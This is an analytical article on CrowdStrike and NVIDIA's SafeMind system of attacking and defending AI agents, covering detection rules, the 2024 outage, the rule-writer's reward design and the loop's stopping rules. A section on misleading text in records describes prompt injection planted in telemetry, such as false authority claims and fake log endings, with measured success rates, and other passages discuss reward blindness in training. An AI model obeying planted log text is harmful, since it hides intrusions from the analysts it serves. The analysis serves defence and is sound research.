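A detection rule only raises an alert. Remediation goes further, for example by blocking an address, disabling an account or repairing the flaw that let the intruder in. NVIDIA blurred the two in its account of the keynote when it wrote that the red agent finds an exploit and the blue agent "closes it". In the design NVIDIA published, the blue agent produces a rule, so the route through the network stays open, although the company is more likely to notice when someone uses it.

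A detection rule may catch an attack too late. If the rule runs every five minutes, an intruder as fast as the one in CrowdStrike's 27-second record case will usually have reached a second machine before the next search begins. On the day it announced SafeMind, CrowdStrike also announced Falcon IQ, a set of more than 50 agents whose tasks include remediation, but it has not explained how the two products work together.

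A wrong remediation does more harm than a wrong alert. A false positive takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time. If a system responds to the same mistake by disabling an account, an employee can't work, and if the account belongs to an important program, a whole service may stop. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* that the risk is even greater in factories and power stations, where the wrong command could disconnect a sensor or stop a controller.

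Koutidis and colleagues let the language model choose only a target and an action from a short list, such as blocking an address, stopping a program or disabling a user. Ordinary software then checks the target's format and builds the command from a template, so the model never writes a command itself. This prevents many strange or destructive actions, but the model can still pick the wrong account to disable. They recommend that a person stay in the loop or that the system act with a delay.

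### The outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released a routine update for its Windows sensor to gather telemetry on possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update was faulty and made computers crash and restart in a loop. Microsoft put the number at about 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows devices, but they included machines at hospitals and airlines, as reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike: Content validation bug led to global outage*.

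The update contained patterns that the sensor matches against activity on the computer. These patterns closely resemble detection rules, and CrowdStrike's detection engineers write them. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mistake made five months earlier. In February, CrowdStrike had introduced a new type of pattern to detect the abuse of named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. Its definition had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

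Nobody noticed the missing value because every pattern of this type, both in testing and in the first releases, had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read that value. One of the two patterns released on 19 July had a specific criterion in that field. CrowdStrike's validation software approved it on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. On customers' computers, the sensor looked for the 21st value in a list of 20 and tried to read invalid memory. The sensor's driver runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error crashes the whole machine.

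If SafeMind's rules are ordinary Falcon searches, they can't cause that kind of crash. Falcon runs searches away from the customer's laptops and servers, on telemetry it has already collected. A bad query may find nothing or far too much, or it may run for 60 minutes until Falcon stops it. Falcon keeps the sensor's built-in rules separate, and customers can't create or edit them. But CrowdStrike could use SafeMind's findings to write new patterns for the sensor, which would bring back the risk of a crash. The company's assurance in 2024 that such patterns are "configuration data", not code, isn't very reassuring, because configuration data triggered the crash.

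The outage also shows how a check can fail when it shares a false assumption with what it checks. SafeMind's rule writer and linter could fail the same way if both rely on an out-of-date list of fields. Replay offers some protection because it runs the query on real records. CrowdStrike now takes an equivalent step by running each new pattern through the sensor's own software. In 2024 it ran a test pattern through that software when it created the new type, but didn't do the same with each later pattern.

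CrowdStrike also began to release new patterns in stages, first to a small test group and then to more customers, pausing between stages to watch for problems. It lists crashes, slow performance and sudden rises in false positives as reasons to withdraw an update. The same procedure would suit SafeMind's rules well, but neither CrowdStrike nor NVIDIA has said whether the rules will go through it.

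### Misleading text in the records

Intruders control some of the text in telemetry, because sensors record the names of the files they create, the web addresses they request and the usernames they try. An intruder can therefore leave a message for any language model that later reads the records, such as a note claiming that an administrator has approved the activity. Researchers call this prompt injection.

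In *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), Pandey and Bhujang tested prompt injection on 200 synthetic log entries for each combination of attack, defence and task. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label an attack harmless. False claims of authority did so 68% of the time when the model had no defences. The model was most vulnerable when writing summaries. Text that imitated the end of the log and a final verdict corrupted 96% of them, or 38% when the model had to choose from fixed answers. Pandey and Bhujang tested only GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old, so the rates are weak evidence of how Nemotron would perform.

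Models differ widely in how often they run commands planted in logs. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models access to cloud logs and let them run commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command word for word, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2% of trials. Shah did not test Nemotron. When Shah told the models to investigate without making changes, the rate fell almost to zero for all but Llama. This suggests that a harness whose only task is to write rules is safer than one that can also alter the network.

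The danger extends to commercial products. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2026, the security company Tenet showed that text in a blocked web request could remain in the firewall's log and later mislead an AI agent that an analyst had asked to review the log. Coker (2026) reports in *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* that the attack worked nine times out of ten against the coding agent Claude Code. Tenet's advice includes having a person approve any command before the agent runs it.

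Filters help to varying degrees. Koutidis and colleagues put NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails in front of a model and raised the share of hostile inputs it caught from 25% to 94.5%, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless log lines. The median request then took 14 seconds on their single machine, which is tolerable for writing rules but slow for stopping an intruder. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues studied agents that keep IT systems running. They reported that removing user-written content from the telemetry reliably blocked their attacks without making the agents worse at their work. Removing that content may be harder in security, where the text an intruder typed is often the best evidence.

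A less drastic approach is to keep the text but mark its source. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) recommends separating the fields a cloud provider generates from those a client supplies, and never letting the software that links events read the client-supplied fields in raw form. The paper's prototype follows this advice in only one place.

NVIDIA has described no test of planted text against SafeMind's defensive harness, but some of the six mechanisms would still help. The action trace gives the harness a second record of the attack, and replay would reject a rule if a false message had led the model to strip out its content. A subtler message might lead the model to add an exception, such as one for programs in a certain folder. If the recorded attack didn't use that folder, the rule would still pass replay, and an intruder could use the exception later. A careful judge might catch the exception,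 provided it hadn't been given the same message.

A human reviewer might also notice the problem, but only if shown the right material. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, most of the corrupted summaries left the attack out or played it down rather than calling it harmless. Someone who approves rules based on a model's summary could therefore miss the problem, so the approval screen should show the rule itself and the events it matched.

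## How the defensive model was trained

SafeMind's rule writer, probably Blue Solano, must turn a request in English into a query that carries it out. NVIDIA calls the model NL2LogScale, presumably short for "natural language to LogScale".

Analysts write LogScale searches in the CrowdStrike Query Language, or CQL. As CrowdStrike's *Queries* explains, a query starts with a list of events from some span of time and passes it through a series of steps. Suppose an analyst wants to know which machines looked up more than 100 different internet domains in the last hour, which can be a sign of malware trying to reach its operators. In simplified form (this is not real CQL), the query might be:

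```
events from the last hour
| keep only domain lookups
| count the different domains for each machine
| keep only machines with more than 100
```

CrowdStrike's *Queries and Querying* advises people to filter first, but a model has to put the last filter here after the count, because that filter uses the count's result.

A query can run without errors and still return the wrong results. For example, if the model counted all lookups instead of different domains, the query would flag every machine that checks the same mail server every few seconds.

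### The earlier model

CrowdStrike had already built a model for this job, apparently around the start of 2026, from Llama Nemotron Super 49B, an older 49-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. In a post about the project, CrowdStrike said its analysts write millions of CQL queries a year, which gave it plenty of real examples. But nobody had written down in English what each query was for, and many were near-copies.

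To remove duplicate queries, CrowdStrike converted each one into a tree of its functions and their arguments. Two queries that list the same columns in a different order, or search for different addresses in the same way, have equivalent trees, so CrowdStrike could treat them as duplicates. It then replaced details such as IP addresses and machine names with realistic fake ones.

Two language models wrote the missing English questions, working backwards from the queries. CrowdStrike had them write as different kinds of user, such as a security analyst or an IT administrator, and at different levels of difficulty. Another model checked the results and suggested improvements. After filtering, CrowdStrike had thousands of human-written queries paired with machine-written questions. A question written from a finished query probably describes it more precisely than a busy analyst would, which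 is one weakness of this method.

CrowdStrike trained the model with LoRA, a cheap method that adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest alone. It also taught the model to write out its reasoning before the query. CrowdStrike then compared it with four other models:

| Model | Valid queries | Semantic score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama Nemotron 49B | 96% | 2.50 |
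| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 2.35 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 72% | 1.88 |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 1.51 |
| Llama Nemotron 49B before fine-tuning | 58% | 1.46 |

The semantic score measures whether a query does what the user asked, by comparing it with reference queries that people had checked. Training clearly improved both scores. CrowdStrike describes the result as "high query validity and semantic accuracy", but half marks are hard to call high. The lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also small, and CrowdStrike doesn't say how many test questions it used.

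CrowdStrike (2026) cited the 96% as evidence of the "production value of open models" when it joined in July 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open models for defence. It left out the semantic score, which matters more for a detection rule because someone will notice an invalid rule before it goes live, but a valid rule that searches for the wrong thing can run for months without raising an alert.

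### Three stages of training

For SafeMind, CrowdStrike moved to a newer and larger base model, Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters and uses about 12 billion at a time. According to the technical report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA first trained the model on 25 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then on worked examples, and then by reinforcement learning. CrowdStrike added three training stages of its own.

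In continual pretraining, a model keeps learning to predict the next token, but on text from one field. NVIDIA describes the text only as "cybersecurity knowledge" and doesn't give its source or size.

CrowdStrike trained the model to imitate 9,349 examples, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Some examples show how to write a detection rule, while others show how to repair a broken one in several steps. They cover 59 types of error that software had generated, perhaps by damaging good queries on purpose. On average, there are at most about 158 repair examples for each type.

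For the training examples, Nemotron 3 Super, the base model, rephrased requests, presumably so that the trained model would recognise the same request in different words. The error messages were real ones from LogScale. Nemotron 3 Ultra wrote out the reasoning, which a person or a model then reviewed for quality. NVIDIA doesn't say who wrote the original requests and queries, but the analysts' queries from the earlier project would be an obvious source.

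The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model wrote its own queries and software scored them. "Verifiable" means that a program can compute the score without relying on the judgment of a person or another model.

NVIDIA has not published how much each stage contributed. The nearest evidence is in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026), which describes another CrowdStrike model, trained to sort alerts into malicious and benign. That model was built from Nemotron 3 Nano, a smaller relative of Super. With a carefully optimised prompt, Nano was right 66.1% of the time. Fine-tuning it on its own successful reasoning raised this to 76.0%, and subsequent reinforcement learning to 82.6%.

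Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning stage did almost as well, at 81.7%. But that version could confidently identify only 44.8% of the malicious alerts, compared with 53.0% for the version with both stages. If query writing is similar, much of NL2LogScale's improvement came from reinforcement learning, which makes the choice of reward important.

### The reward

CrowdStrike ran this stage in NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's software for building training environments. According to NVIDIA's *Resources Server*, an environment carries out the model's actions, keeps each attempt separate, and returns a reward through a function called `verify`. Here, the action was running a query in LogScale.

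If LogScale rejected the query, the model received the real error message and could try to repair it, up to five times. A query that was still invalid earned zero. Once a query was valid, the environment ran it and a reference query on the same synthetic logs, meaning made-up records. The reward was the F1 overlap between the events that the two queries returned:

```
precision = shared events / events the model's query returned
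recall    = shared events / events the reference query returned
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Suppose the model's query returns 50 events, the reference returns 40, and 30 events appear in both lists. Precision is 30/50, or 0.60, and recall is 30/40, or 0.75. F1 is 0.90 divided by 1.35, so the reward is 0.67.

F1 is better here than a simple average of precision and recall because it gives a low score to a query that returns everything. In a log of 10,000 events, such a query would find all 40 events that the reference found, so its recall would be 1, but its precision would be only 0.004. The simple average would be about 0.5, while F1 would be about 0.008. The reward therefore discourages noisy queries, at least on the synthetic logs.

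Researchers use similar rewards to train models that write SQL, the standard database language. *Reinforcing Code Generation* (2025) gives partial credit for overlap between the returned and correct results, and *SQLConductor* (2026) uses an F1 score. Both also give a large bonus for an exactly correct result. NVIDIA mentions no such bonus for NL2LogScale. Without one, a query that returns 39 of the 40 correct events and nothing else earns 0.99, so finding the last event would add little to the reward, even if that event would have exposed the intruder.

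NVIDIA doesn't mention a deduction for repairs either, so a query that became valid on the fifth attempt apparently earns as much as one that was valid on the first. This seems reasonable, since SafeMind's defensive harness also lets the model correct its mistakes.

### How the scores change the model

A score of 0.67 isn't enough on its own to tell the training software whether a query was good. It might be an excellent result for a hard request and a poor one for an easy request. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, deals with this by having the model answer the same request several times and comparing the answers. Each answer gets an advantage:

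```
advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

Suppose the model writes four queries for one request, and they earn 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.31, so the advantages are about −1.6, 0, 1.0 and 0.6. Training makes the model less likely to write the first query again and more likely to write the last two. It has no reason to change how often the model writes the second. (Some software computes the standard deviation with a slightly different formula, which gives 0.36 here and smaller advantages.)

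Older methods train a second model, called a critic, to predict how well an answer should score. *OR Else* (2026) points out that GRPO removes the need to train and store a critic, but that the quality of its estimates depends on the size of the group and how much the rewards vary.

NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL*, a guide to the software that updated CrowdStrike's model, gives the quantity that training tries to increase. Its main term, for each token, is:

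```
min( ratio × advantage,  clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )
```

The ratio is the token's new probability divided by its probability before the update. If ε is 0.2, there is no added benefit in training to raising the probability of a token from a good query by more than 20% in a single update, which limits how much one lucky query can change the model. The guide also describes a penalty for differing too much from a fixed reference copy of the model. NVIDIA has not published CrowdStrike's settings, including the number of queries in each group.

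A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. Khanna and colleagues also used GRPO, but gave a reward of 1 for a correct verdict in the right format and 0 for anything else. By the end of training, every attempt was correct for about three-quarters of the alerts, so the model learned nothing more from them. Using F1 as the reward makes such ties less common, because two imperfect queries will usually earn different amounts.

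It can also exaggerate tiny differences. If four queries score 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71, the last has an advantage of 1.7. That is larger than the advantage of the best query in the previous example. NVIDIA offers an optional limit on advantages for training runs that become unstable in this way.

### Agreement with a reference query

The reward trains the model to write rules that agree with a reference query on synthetic logs. This is a sensible way to train a model that translates requests into rules. If Nemotron 3 Ultra, the model that runs the investigation, requests a rule about remote-help sessions followed by new programs, the rule writer should produce it. But whether the rule catches the next attack also depends on whether Ultra requested the right rule, which the reward doesn't measure. NVIDIA describes no training stage that rewards the model for writing a rule that catches a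 new attack.

The reference query also limits what the model can learn. For example, if the task is to write a rule that detects stolen files leaving the company, the reference query might find 40 events, all involving file-transfer tools. The model's query might find the same 40 and another 20 in which the thief used a web browser. The model's query is better, but it would get a higher reward if it missed the browser thefts, because the extra 20 events count as errors. They lower precision to 0.67 and the reward to 0.80.

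A different problem arises when a good query and a bad one return the same events. Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, studied this in SQL. They measured how sensitive a reward is to a type of error by comparing the average reward of queries with the error and queries without it:

```
sensitivity = | average reward with the error − average reward without it |
```

They proved that when the sensitivity is zero, training of this kind has no systematic tendency to remove the error. In one of their examples, a query counts female students correctly but uses an unnecessary table of courses. It receives full reward because the answer is right, although it is slower and more likely to break if someone reorganises the database.

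They then simulated GRPO with two kinds of error. After 2,000 steps, errors that usually changed the result had fallen from 30% of queries to 0.4%, while errors that never changed the result were still at 20%. The simulation tracked only these two error rates, not a real language model, so it demonstrates the mechanism but can't show how large the effect would be in NL2LogScale.

A similar problem can arise with detection rules. If the synthetic logs contain an attack on only one laptop, a rule that names the laptop and a rule that describes the intruder's behaviour can return the same events and earn the same reward. SafeMind's linter would later reject the first rule, but the model would not have learned to avoid writing it. Nair and colleagues found that adding error checks to the reward removed such errors, even when the checks were often wrong. CrowdStrike could likewise add its linter's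 checks to the reward, but NVIDIA doesn't mention CrowdStrike doing so.

How much the model learns from the reward also depends on the logs. If they contain 40 suspicious events and nothing that resembles them, a careless query will score as well as a precise one. Good synthetic logs would need many harmless events that look suspicious, such as a legitimate technician downloading a tool during a remote session. NVIDIA has not described what the logs contain or who made them.

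CrowdStrike also has not explained exactly how it compares query results. *DualSQL* (2026) warns that a common method of comparing SQL results ignores duplicate rows and row order, so it accepts some wrong queries. Both can matter in security. For example, ten failed logins mean something different from one. Some CQL queries return a count instead of a list of events, and it is unclear how a measure of overlap between events would apply to them.

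Before training their alert classifier, Khanna and colleagues at CrowdStrike used software to search for the best prompt. When the software scored prompts only by accuracy, it found one that was right about 87.5% of the time. But that prompt relied on rigid numerical cut-offs, such as calling any sufficiently common program benign. The researchers thought these rules were brittle and their explanations useless to analysts. They then had another model rate each prompt on five qualities, including flexibility, and multiplied the prompt's accuracy by its lowest rating to get a new score. They used the prompt that scored highest, although it was right only 72.0% of the time.

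Results can change quickly on real telemetry. In the same work, Khanna and colleagues set a confidence threshold at which 98.0% of the alerts their finished system called benign really were benign. On alerts from the following week, the figure was 90.8%. Synthetic logs probably differ from a customer's telemetry more than one week's alerts differ from the next.

### Where the training data came from

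In its publicity, CrowdStrike describes SafeMind's training data as telemetry, threat intelligence, analysts' annotations and investigation records, a very different account from the one in NVIDIA's technical post. "Every breach we've stopped has trained the model", CrowdStrike writes on its page about the lab. In a post about how people train its agents, CrowdStrike says the annotations come from Falcon Complete, its service for monitoring customers' networks. They record which signals mattered to an analyst and why the analyst acted.

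NVIDIA's account of NL2LogScale mentions none of these by name. It documents rephrased requests, error messages, reasoning written by a model, and synthetic logs. The investigation records may have gone into continual pretraining, which NVIDIA describes in the least detail, or into Red Tempest, so the two accounts don't contradict each other. But the documented training mostly teaches a model to write CQL, which is much less than absorbing fifteen years of experience in stopping intruders.

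CrowdStrike trains a separate model, which sorts alerts, on its analysts' judgements. Khanna and colleagues used 388,336 alerts that people had labelled over eight weeks, and the training reward depended directly on those labels. CrowdStrike describes this kind of learning from confirmed outcomes in its publicity, and has documented it well for the alert-sorting model but not for the model that writes SafeMind's rules.

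CrowdStrike doesn't say in the launch release or on the lab page whether customers agreed to their data being used for training, whether they can refuse, or how it removes identifying details. Its contracts may cover some of this. Telemetry can include command lines, file paths and usernames, and an investigation record describes how someone broke into a particular company. Language models sometimes reproduce pieces of their training data, and a description of one customer's weak points would help an intruder.

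CrowdStrike disclosed more about its earlier query writer. The queries came from its own analysts, and the software that replaced sensitive details had an F1 score of 99.35%. That score is very good, but the software could still have missed up to 1.3% of the details. CrowdStrike has not published a comparable figure for SafeMind.

### Why CrowdStrike started from an open-weight model

This kind of data is the best reason to use an open-weight base model, and CrowdStrike's post about the alliance listed less exposure of sensitive telemetry among the advantages. No rival AI company needs to see SafeMind's data, although some of the data leaves CrowdStrike because training runs on CoreWeave's cloud.

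Khanna and colleagues at CrowdStrike wanted the strongest possible model to improve their prompts, but their "legal environment" allowed only open-weight models that corporate security had approved. They used Nemotron 3 Super and made up for its weaker reasoning with a much longer search. The rule can't have been absolute, because they also tested three Claude models on 1,000 of the alerts.

That test also supports specialised training. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the three, was right 66.6% of the time, about the same as the untrained Nemotron 3 Nano and well below the trained system's 82.6% on the full test set. Part of the gap probably reflects CrowdStrike's own conventions for labelling alerts, which Claude could not have learned. Still, a security company wants a model that follows its conventions, and the finished model is small enough to process many alerts cheaply.

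The base model is open, and defenders can inspect it to an unusual degree. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* training guide explains how to download the data used for reinforcement learning and repeat the process, so customers worried about what NVIDIA put into the model can at least examine that data.

CrowdStrike has not published Blue Solano's training data or offered the model for public download, so customers can inspect the foundation but not what CrowdStrike built on it. Even the full parameters would be of limited use to most customers, because nobody can work out which attacks a model will miss by reading billions of numbers. The practical benefit of access is that outsiders can run as many tests as they like on logs they choose, which they can do with Blue Solano only if CrowdStrike gives them access.

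## Repeating the contest until no attack succeeds

Once a new rule is live in the simulated network, the attacking harness pursues the same objective again, such as copying a particular database, without replaying the recorded attack. NVIDIA describes the retest as "independently seeded", meaning the random choices behind the model's output start afresh. The agent may therefore use other commands, tools or machines even before it tries to avoid the rule.

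The harness then receives the alerts and information about the rule, and the agent looks for another route or a way to follow the old one unnoticed. NVIDIA wants the attacker to have "full knowledge of the defense", which real intruders rarely have. An intruder who lost access might never work out which event exposed them, but an agent that can read the remote-help rule from the earlier example can wait until the rule's 15-minute limit has passed.

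This is a demanding test, though it could also waste rounds on trivial changes. If the defenders extend the limit to an hour, the agent can wait 61 minutes. Each extension also causes more false positives, because the rule then covers more legitimate work. It would be better to drop the time limit and rely on something the intruder can't easily change.

NVIDIA doesn't define the "viable" paths the attacker looks for. Since SafeMind's rules only raise alerts, a viable path is probably one that reaches the objective without triggering an alert. If so, the loop ends when every attack triggers an alert, although NVIDIA wrote in its account of the keynote that it ends when "attacks are unsuccessful".

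NVIDIA's technical post doesn't report how many rounds the loop ran or whether it reached the point where no attack succeeded. In the published test, the defensive system wrote rules based on a recorded attack and NVIDIA tried them against new attacks, which is roughly one round.

### Two meanings of "coevolution"

Both companies call this process coevolution, a term from biology for species influencing each other's evolution. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (Hemberg, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to a classic paper on insects and plants. In computing, it usually means that two sets of programs improve by competing with each other.

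CrowdStrike's publicity suggests that SafeMind's models improve in this way. In its launch release, CrowdStrike described a system that "continuously pits the models against each other to improve", and Kurtz said that it "gets smarter with every cycle". CrowdStrike also says on its page about the lab that the system "learns".

NVIDIA's technical account describes a narrower process, with changes between rounds to the detection rules and to the agents' context, the text and records they work from. It doesn't describe any change between rounds to the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The only model it describes training is the rule writer, which learned from prepared examples and synthetic logs. NVIDIA doesn't list attacks from the loop among that data. CrowdStrike may retrain its models on the loop's results, but it hasn't described doing so.

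A system can still learn without retraining. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents, cites surveys that separate changes to weights from changes to memory and tools. It points out that defences based on weight updates need retraining whenever the attacks or the base model change. CrowdStrike lists memory and feedback among its harness's functions, and an agent with notes on 20 failed attacks should be better at choosing its next one.

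The distinction matters to customers because an engineer can read a new rule and delete it if it causes trouble, but can't do that with a change to a model's weights. Updated weights, though, would carry a new skill from one customer's network to the next. If Red Tempest's weights stay fixed, it will begin each job with the same ability, plus whatever notes CrowdStrike lets it keep.

Fixed weights may also limit how hard the attacker can push the defence. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a system that trains an attacker and a defender together, although both are language models and the attacks target the defending model, not a computer network. The researchers compared this with using untrained attackers, some of which could query the defender and refine their attacks, and found that joint training was the most scalable way to make the defender robust. The loop that NVIDIA documents is closer to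 using an untrained attacker that refines its attacks.

### What it means when the attacker gives up

NVIDIA states the stopping rule in two ways in the same post. It says that the attacker continues until it "finds no further viable route", and also that the loop runs until "no further viable path remains". These are equivalent only if the attacker can find every viable route.

Suppose a network has five routes to the database, and each round closes the one the attacker just used. If the attacker can find all five, none will be left after five rounds. If it can find only three, the loop will end after three rounds with two routes still open. In both cases, the log ends with the same entry, a search that found nothing.

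The attacker misses some routes by chance, and more attempts will help it find them. If one route remains and each attempt has a 20% chance of finding it, a single failure is weak evidence that no route remains. Ten failures in a row would still happen about 11% of the time (0.8^10), and it takes 14 to bring that below 5%. A customer should therefore ask how many failed attempts SafeMind requires before it stops. More attempts won't help, however, if the attacker lacks the skill to find the route at all.

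Experiments with trained attackers show how much skill can matter. For years, researchers have trained small attacking and defending programs in simulators such as CybORG, which models a company network as a series of simple moves. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) used a 13-machine CybORG network from a public competition, in which the attacker's goal was to disrupt a critical server. The competition's winning defender had a perfect record against the two scripted attackers its developers had prepared it for.

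Potteiger and colleagues then trained new attackers against this defender without giving them any new abilities. One attacker, which learned from the competition's scoring system, disrupted the server in 3% of time steps. Another, which was rewarded for each stage of progress towards the server, disrupted it in 66% on the same network and against the same defender. As in the AI Security Institute's tests on Zero Energy, the result depended on the attacker.

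A language model can miss a route in the same way. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attack simulated networks containing "flags", files that an attacker captures to score. Several of them work for the security company Alias Robotics, whose model was one of the defenders. On an undefended network of 30 machines, Claude took 20 flags. It never found the open connection to the database servers, so the other ten flags were safe only by luck. Each session lasted only an hour, and newer models are far more capable, but under a stopping rule like NVIDIA's, those databases would have counted as secure.

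The experiment also shows that closing one route can help very little. On a smaller network, a defending agent secured one of two web servers within five minutes. Claude then used an identical flaw on the other server and captured four of the six flags. A rule describing how the flaw is used on any server would have covered both, which is a good argument for SafeMind's ban on rules that name a machine.

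An attacker may also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the defence. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) trained attackers on five versions of a network that differed only in their machines' addresses, then tested them on a sixth. The new addresses alone could cause a large drop in performance. Attackers based on language models performed better but sometimes got stuck repeating invalid actions. If Red Tempest gets stuck like that, the log should record the failure as a fault in the attacker rather than as evidence that the network is secure.

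A defence can also easily satisfy the stopping rule by accident. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave the defending agents control of every machine in the larger network, Claude captured no flags because the agents had made all the servers unreachable. SafeMind's rules can't make servers unreachable, but a rule that flagged every program as malicious would similarly end the loop after one round, because no attack could go undetected. A sound stopping rule needs a limit on false positives as well as a search for undetected attacks.

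When an attacker stops succeeding, the best check is to try another attacker. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) describes such a test on software that detects online influence campaigns. The researchers froze four finished detectors and trained new opponents against each. In the worst case, the detector with the fullest training missed 23% of the hostile activity, one that had coevolved with only one type of opponent missed 64%, and one trained on fixed examples missed 81%.

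CrowdStrike could run a comparable test fairly easily, since its harnesses also work with other companies' models. When Red Tempest can no longer find a successful attack, CrowdStrike could freeze the rules and have a different frontier model attack the same simulated network. Neither company has described doing this.

### How two adapting opponents can go in circles

The example with five routes assumes that a closed route stays closed. If it doesn't, the contest may never end. Suppose an intruder has two ways in, a fake remote-help call and a stolen password. The defenders have a rule for each but can run only one at a time:

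| | Remote-help attack | Stolen-password attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Remote-help rule** | detected | missed |
| **Stolen-password rule** | missed | detected |

The defenders start with the remote-help rule, so the intruder switches to a stolen password. The defenders then switch to the other rule, the intruder goes back to remote help, and the defenders return to their first rule. Each side makes the best reply to its opponent's last move, but after four moves they are back where they started and the network is no safer.

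If the defenders must choose one rule, they do best by choosing at random, with equal chances. Then either attack has a 50% chance of detection, and the intruder gains nothing by switching. This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing alone.

Detection rules offer a much better answer because Falcon can run both at once. If the defenders keep the remote-help rule when they add the other, the intruder can't evade detection by returning to the earlier attack. The same argument works for any finite number of attacks. Each round removes at least one attack from the undetected list and never puts one back, so the list must eventually be empty or contain only attacks the attacker can't find. NVIDIA's aim of strengthening coverage with each cycle implies that old rules stay live, though NVIDIA doesn't say so outright.

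The argument fails if the defenders change an old rule. NVIDIA says that SafeMind can refine existing detections as well as create new ones, and a rule rewritten to catch a new attack may stop catching an earlier one. CrowdStrike could prevent this by replaying every earlier recording after each change. The argument also fails if the customer changes the network and opens a new route, or if the attacker has endless small variations to try, as with the agent that keeps waiting one minute longer.

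Models are more vulnerable to cycling than a collection of rules, because training on new opponents can overwrite what a model learned about old ones. Hemberg and colleagues saw signs of cycling when they evolved teams of attackers and defenders in another CybORG network. Against a fixed attacker, some randomly generated defenders achieved a perfect score. When both sides evolved, scores fluctuated and neither side could sustain its best results. In one set-up, the scores showed signs of swinging back and forth. The experiment was small, with ten candidates per side and six trials, and the researchers didn't test the finished teams against new opponents.

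*PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test in a much simpler game. An attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource, and each gives up points to take it over. One defender trained against five types of attacker in turn, while others trained against a changing mixture of all five. The defender that met them in turn scored 23.5 points against the last attacker, almost as many as a specialist trained only against it. Against the second attacker in the sequence, it scored 9.2, while a specialist for that attacker scored 42.0.

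It still did well against the attacker it had met first, so it hadn't forgotten everything. But against variants that neither defender had seen, it averaged about 14 points, while a defender trained on the mixture averaged about 32. A single contested resource is very different from a company network, so the result is better evidence that the training method helps than of how much it helps.

Potteiger and colleagues found a similar benefit in their more realistic network. A newer defender had withstood every attacker with the original abilities. The researchers then let attackers learn to flood machines with traffic or break in more stealthily, and these attackers disrupted the server in 43% to 71% of time steps, depending on which new abilities they had. After the researchers retrained the defender against the new attacker and the two original scripted ones together, disruption fell to between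 0% and 8%. The defender still stopped both scripted attackers, though its overall score dropped slightly.

However, Potteiger and colleagues stopped after one cycle and didn't train another attacker against the improved defender. Their first experiment suggests that such an attacker might have found a new weakness. If CrowdStrike retrains Blue Solano or Red Tempest on the loop's results, it should keep old opponents in the training mixture and test the retrained model against opponents that were never in that mixture.

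Defenders also succeed less often when they move to a new network. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites experiments in which defenders' success rate fell as low as 66% when they moved from an abstract simulation to a network running real software. SafeMind's range already runs real sensors, so it should avoid some of this problem.

Game theory has a more systematic way to keep old opponents. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes a method that stores every attacker and defender trained so far and finds the best mixture for each side. It then trains a new attacker against the mixture of defenders and a new defender against the mixture of attackers, and stops when neither does better than its side's existing mixture.

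That is a stronger stopping rule than one attacker's failure because it tests both sides against the whole history, but it still depends on how good the new attackers and defenders are. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) points out that the method is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium only if each new attacker or defender is the best possible reply, and that computing such a reply in a large network is intractable.

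### The cost of keeping every rule

Old rules prevent cycles but continue to raise false positives, and the total can be large even when each rule raises only a few. If 200 rules each raise two false positives a day and each takes five minutes to check, analysts will spend more than 33 hours a day on them. CrowdStrike would therefore need to limit false positives across the whole collection as well as for each rule.

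Each additional defence may also help less than the last. *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models propose changes to firewalls, routers and other machines, then repeat the original attack to see whether the changes work. The system rejects any change that breaks ordinary network connections. About 47% of the proposed changes disrupted the attack and passed this check. When the researchers added successful changes one after another, the reduction in completed attack steps levelled off at 52% by the fourth. The attacker could still complete nearly half of its steps, even though it followed a script and never adapted.

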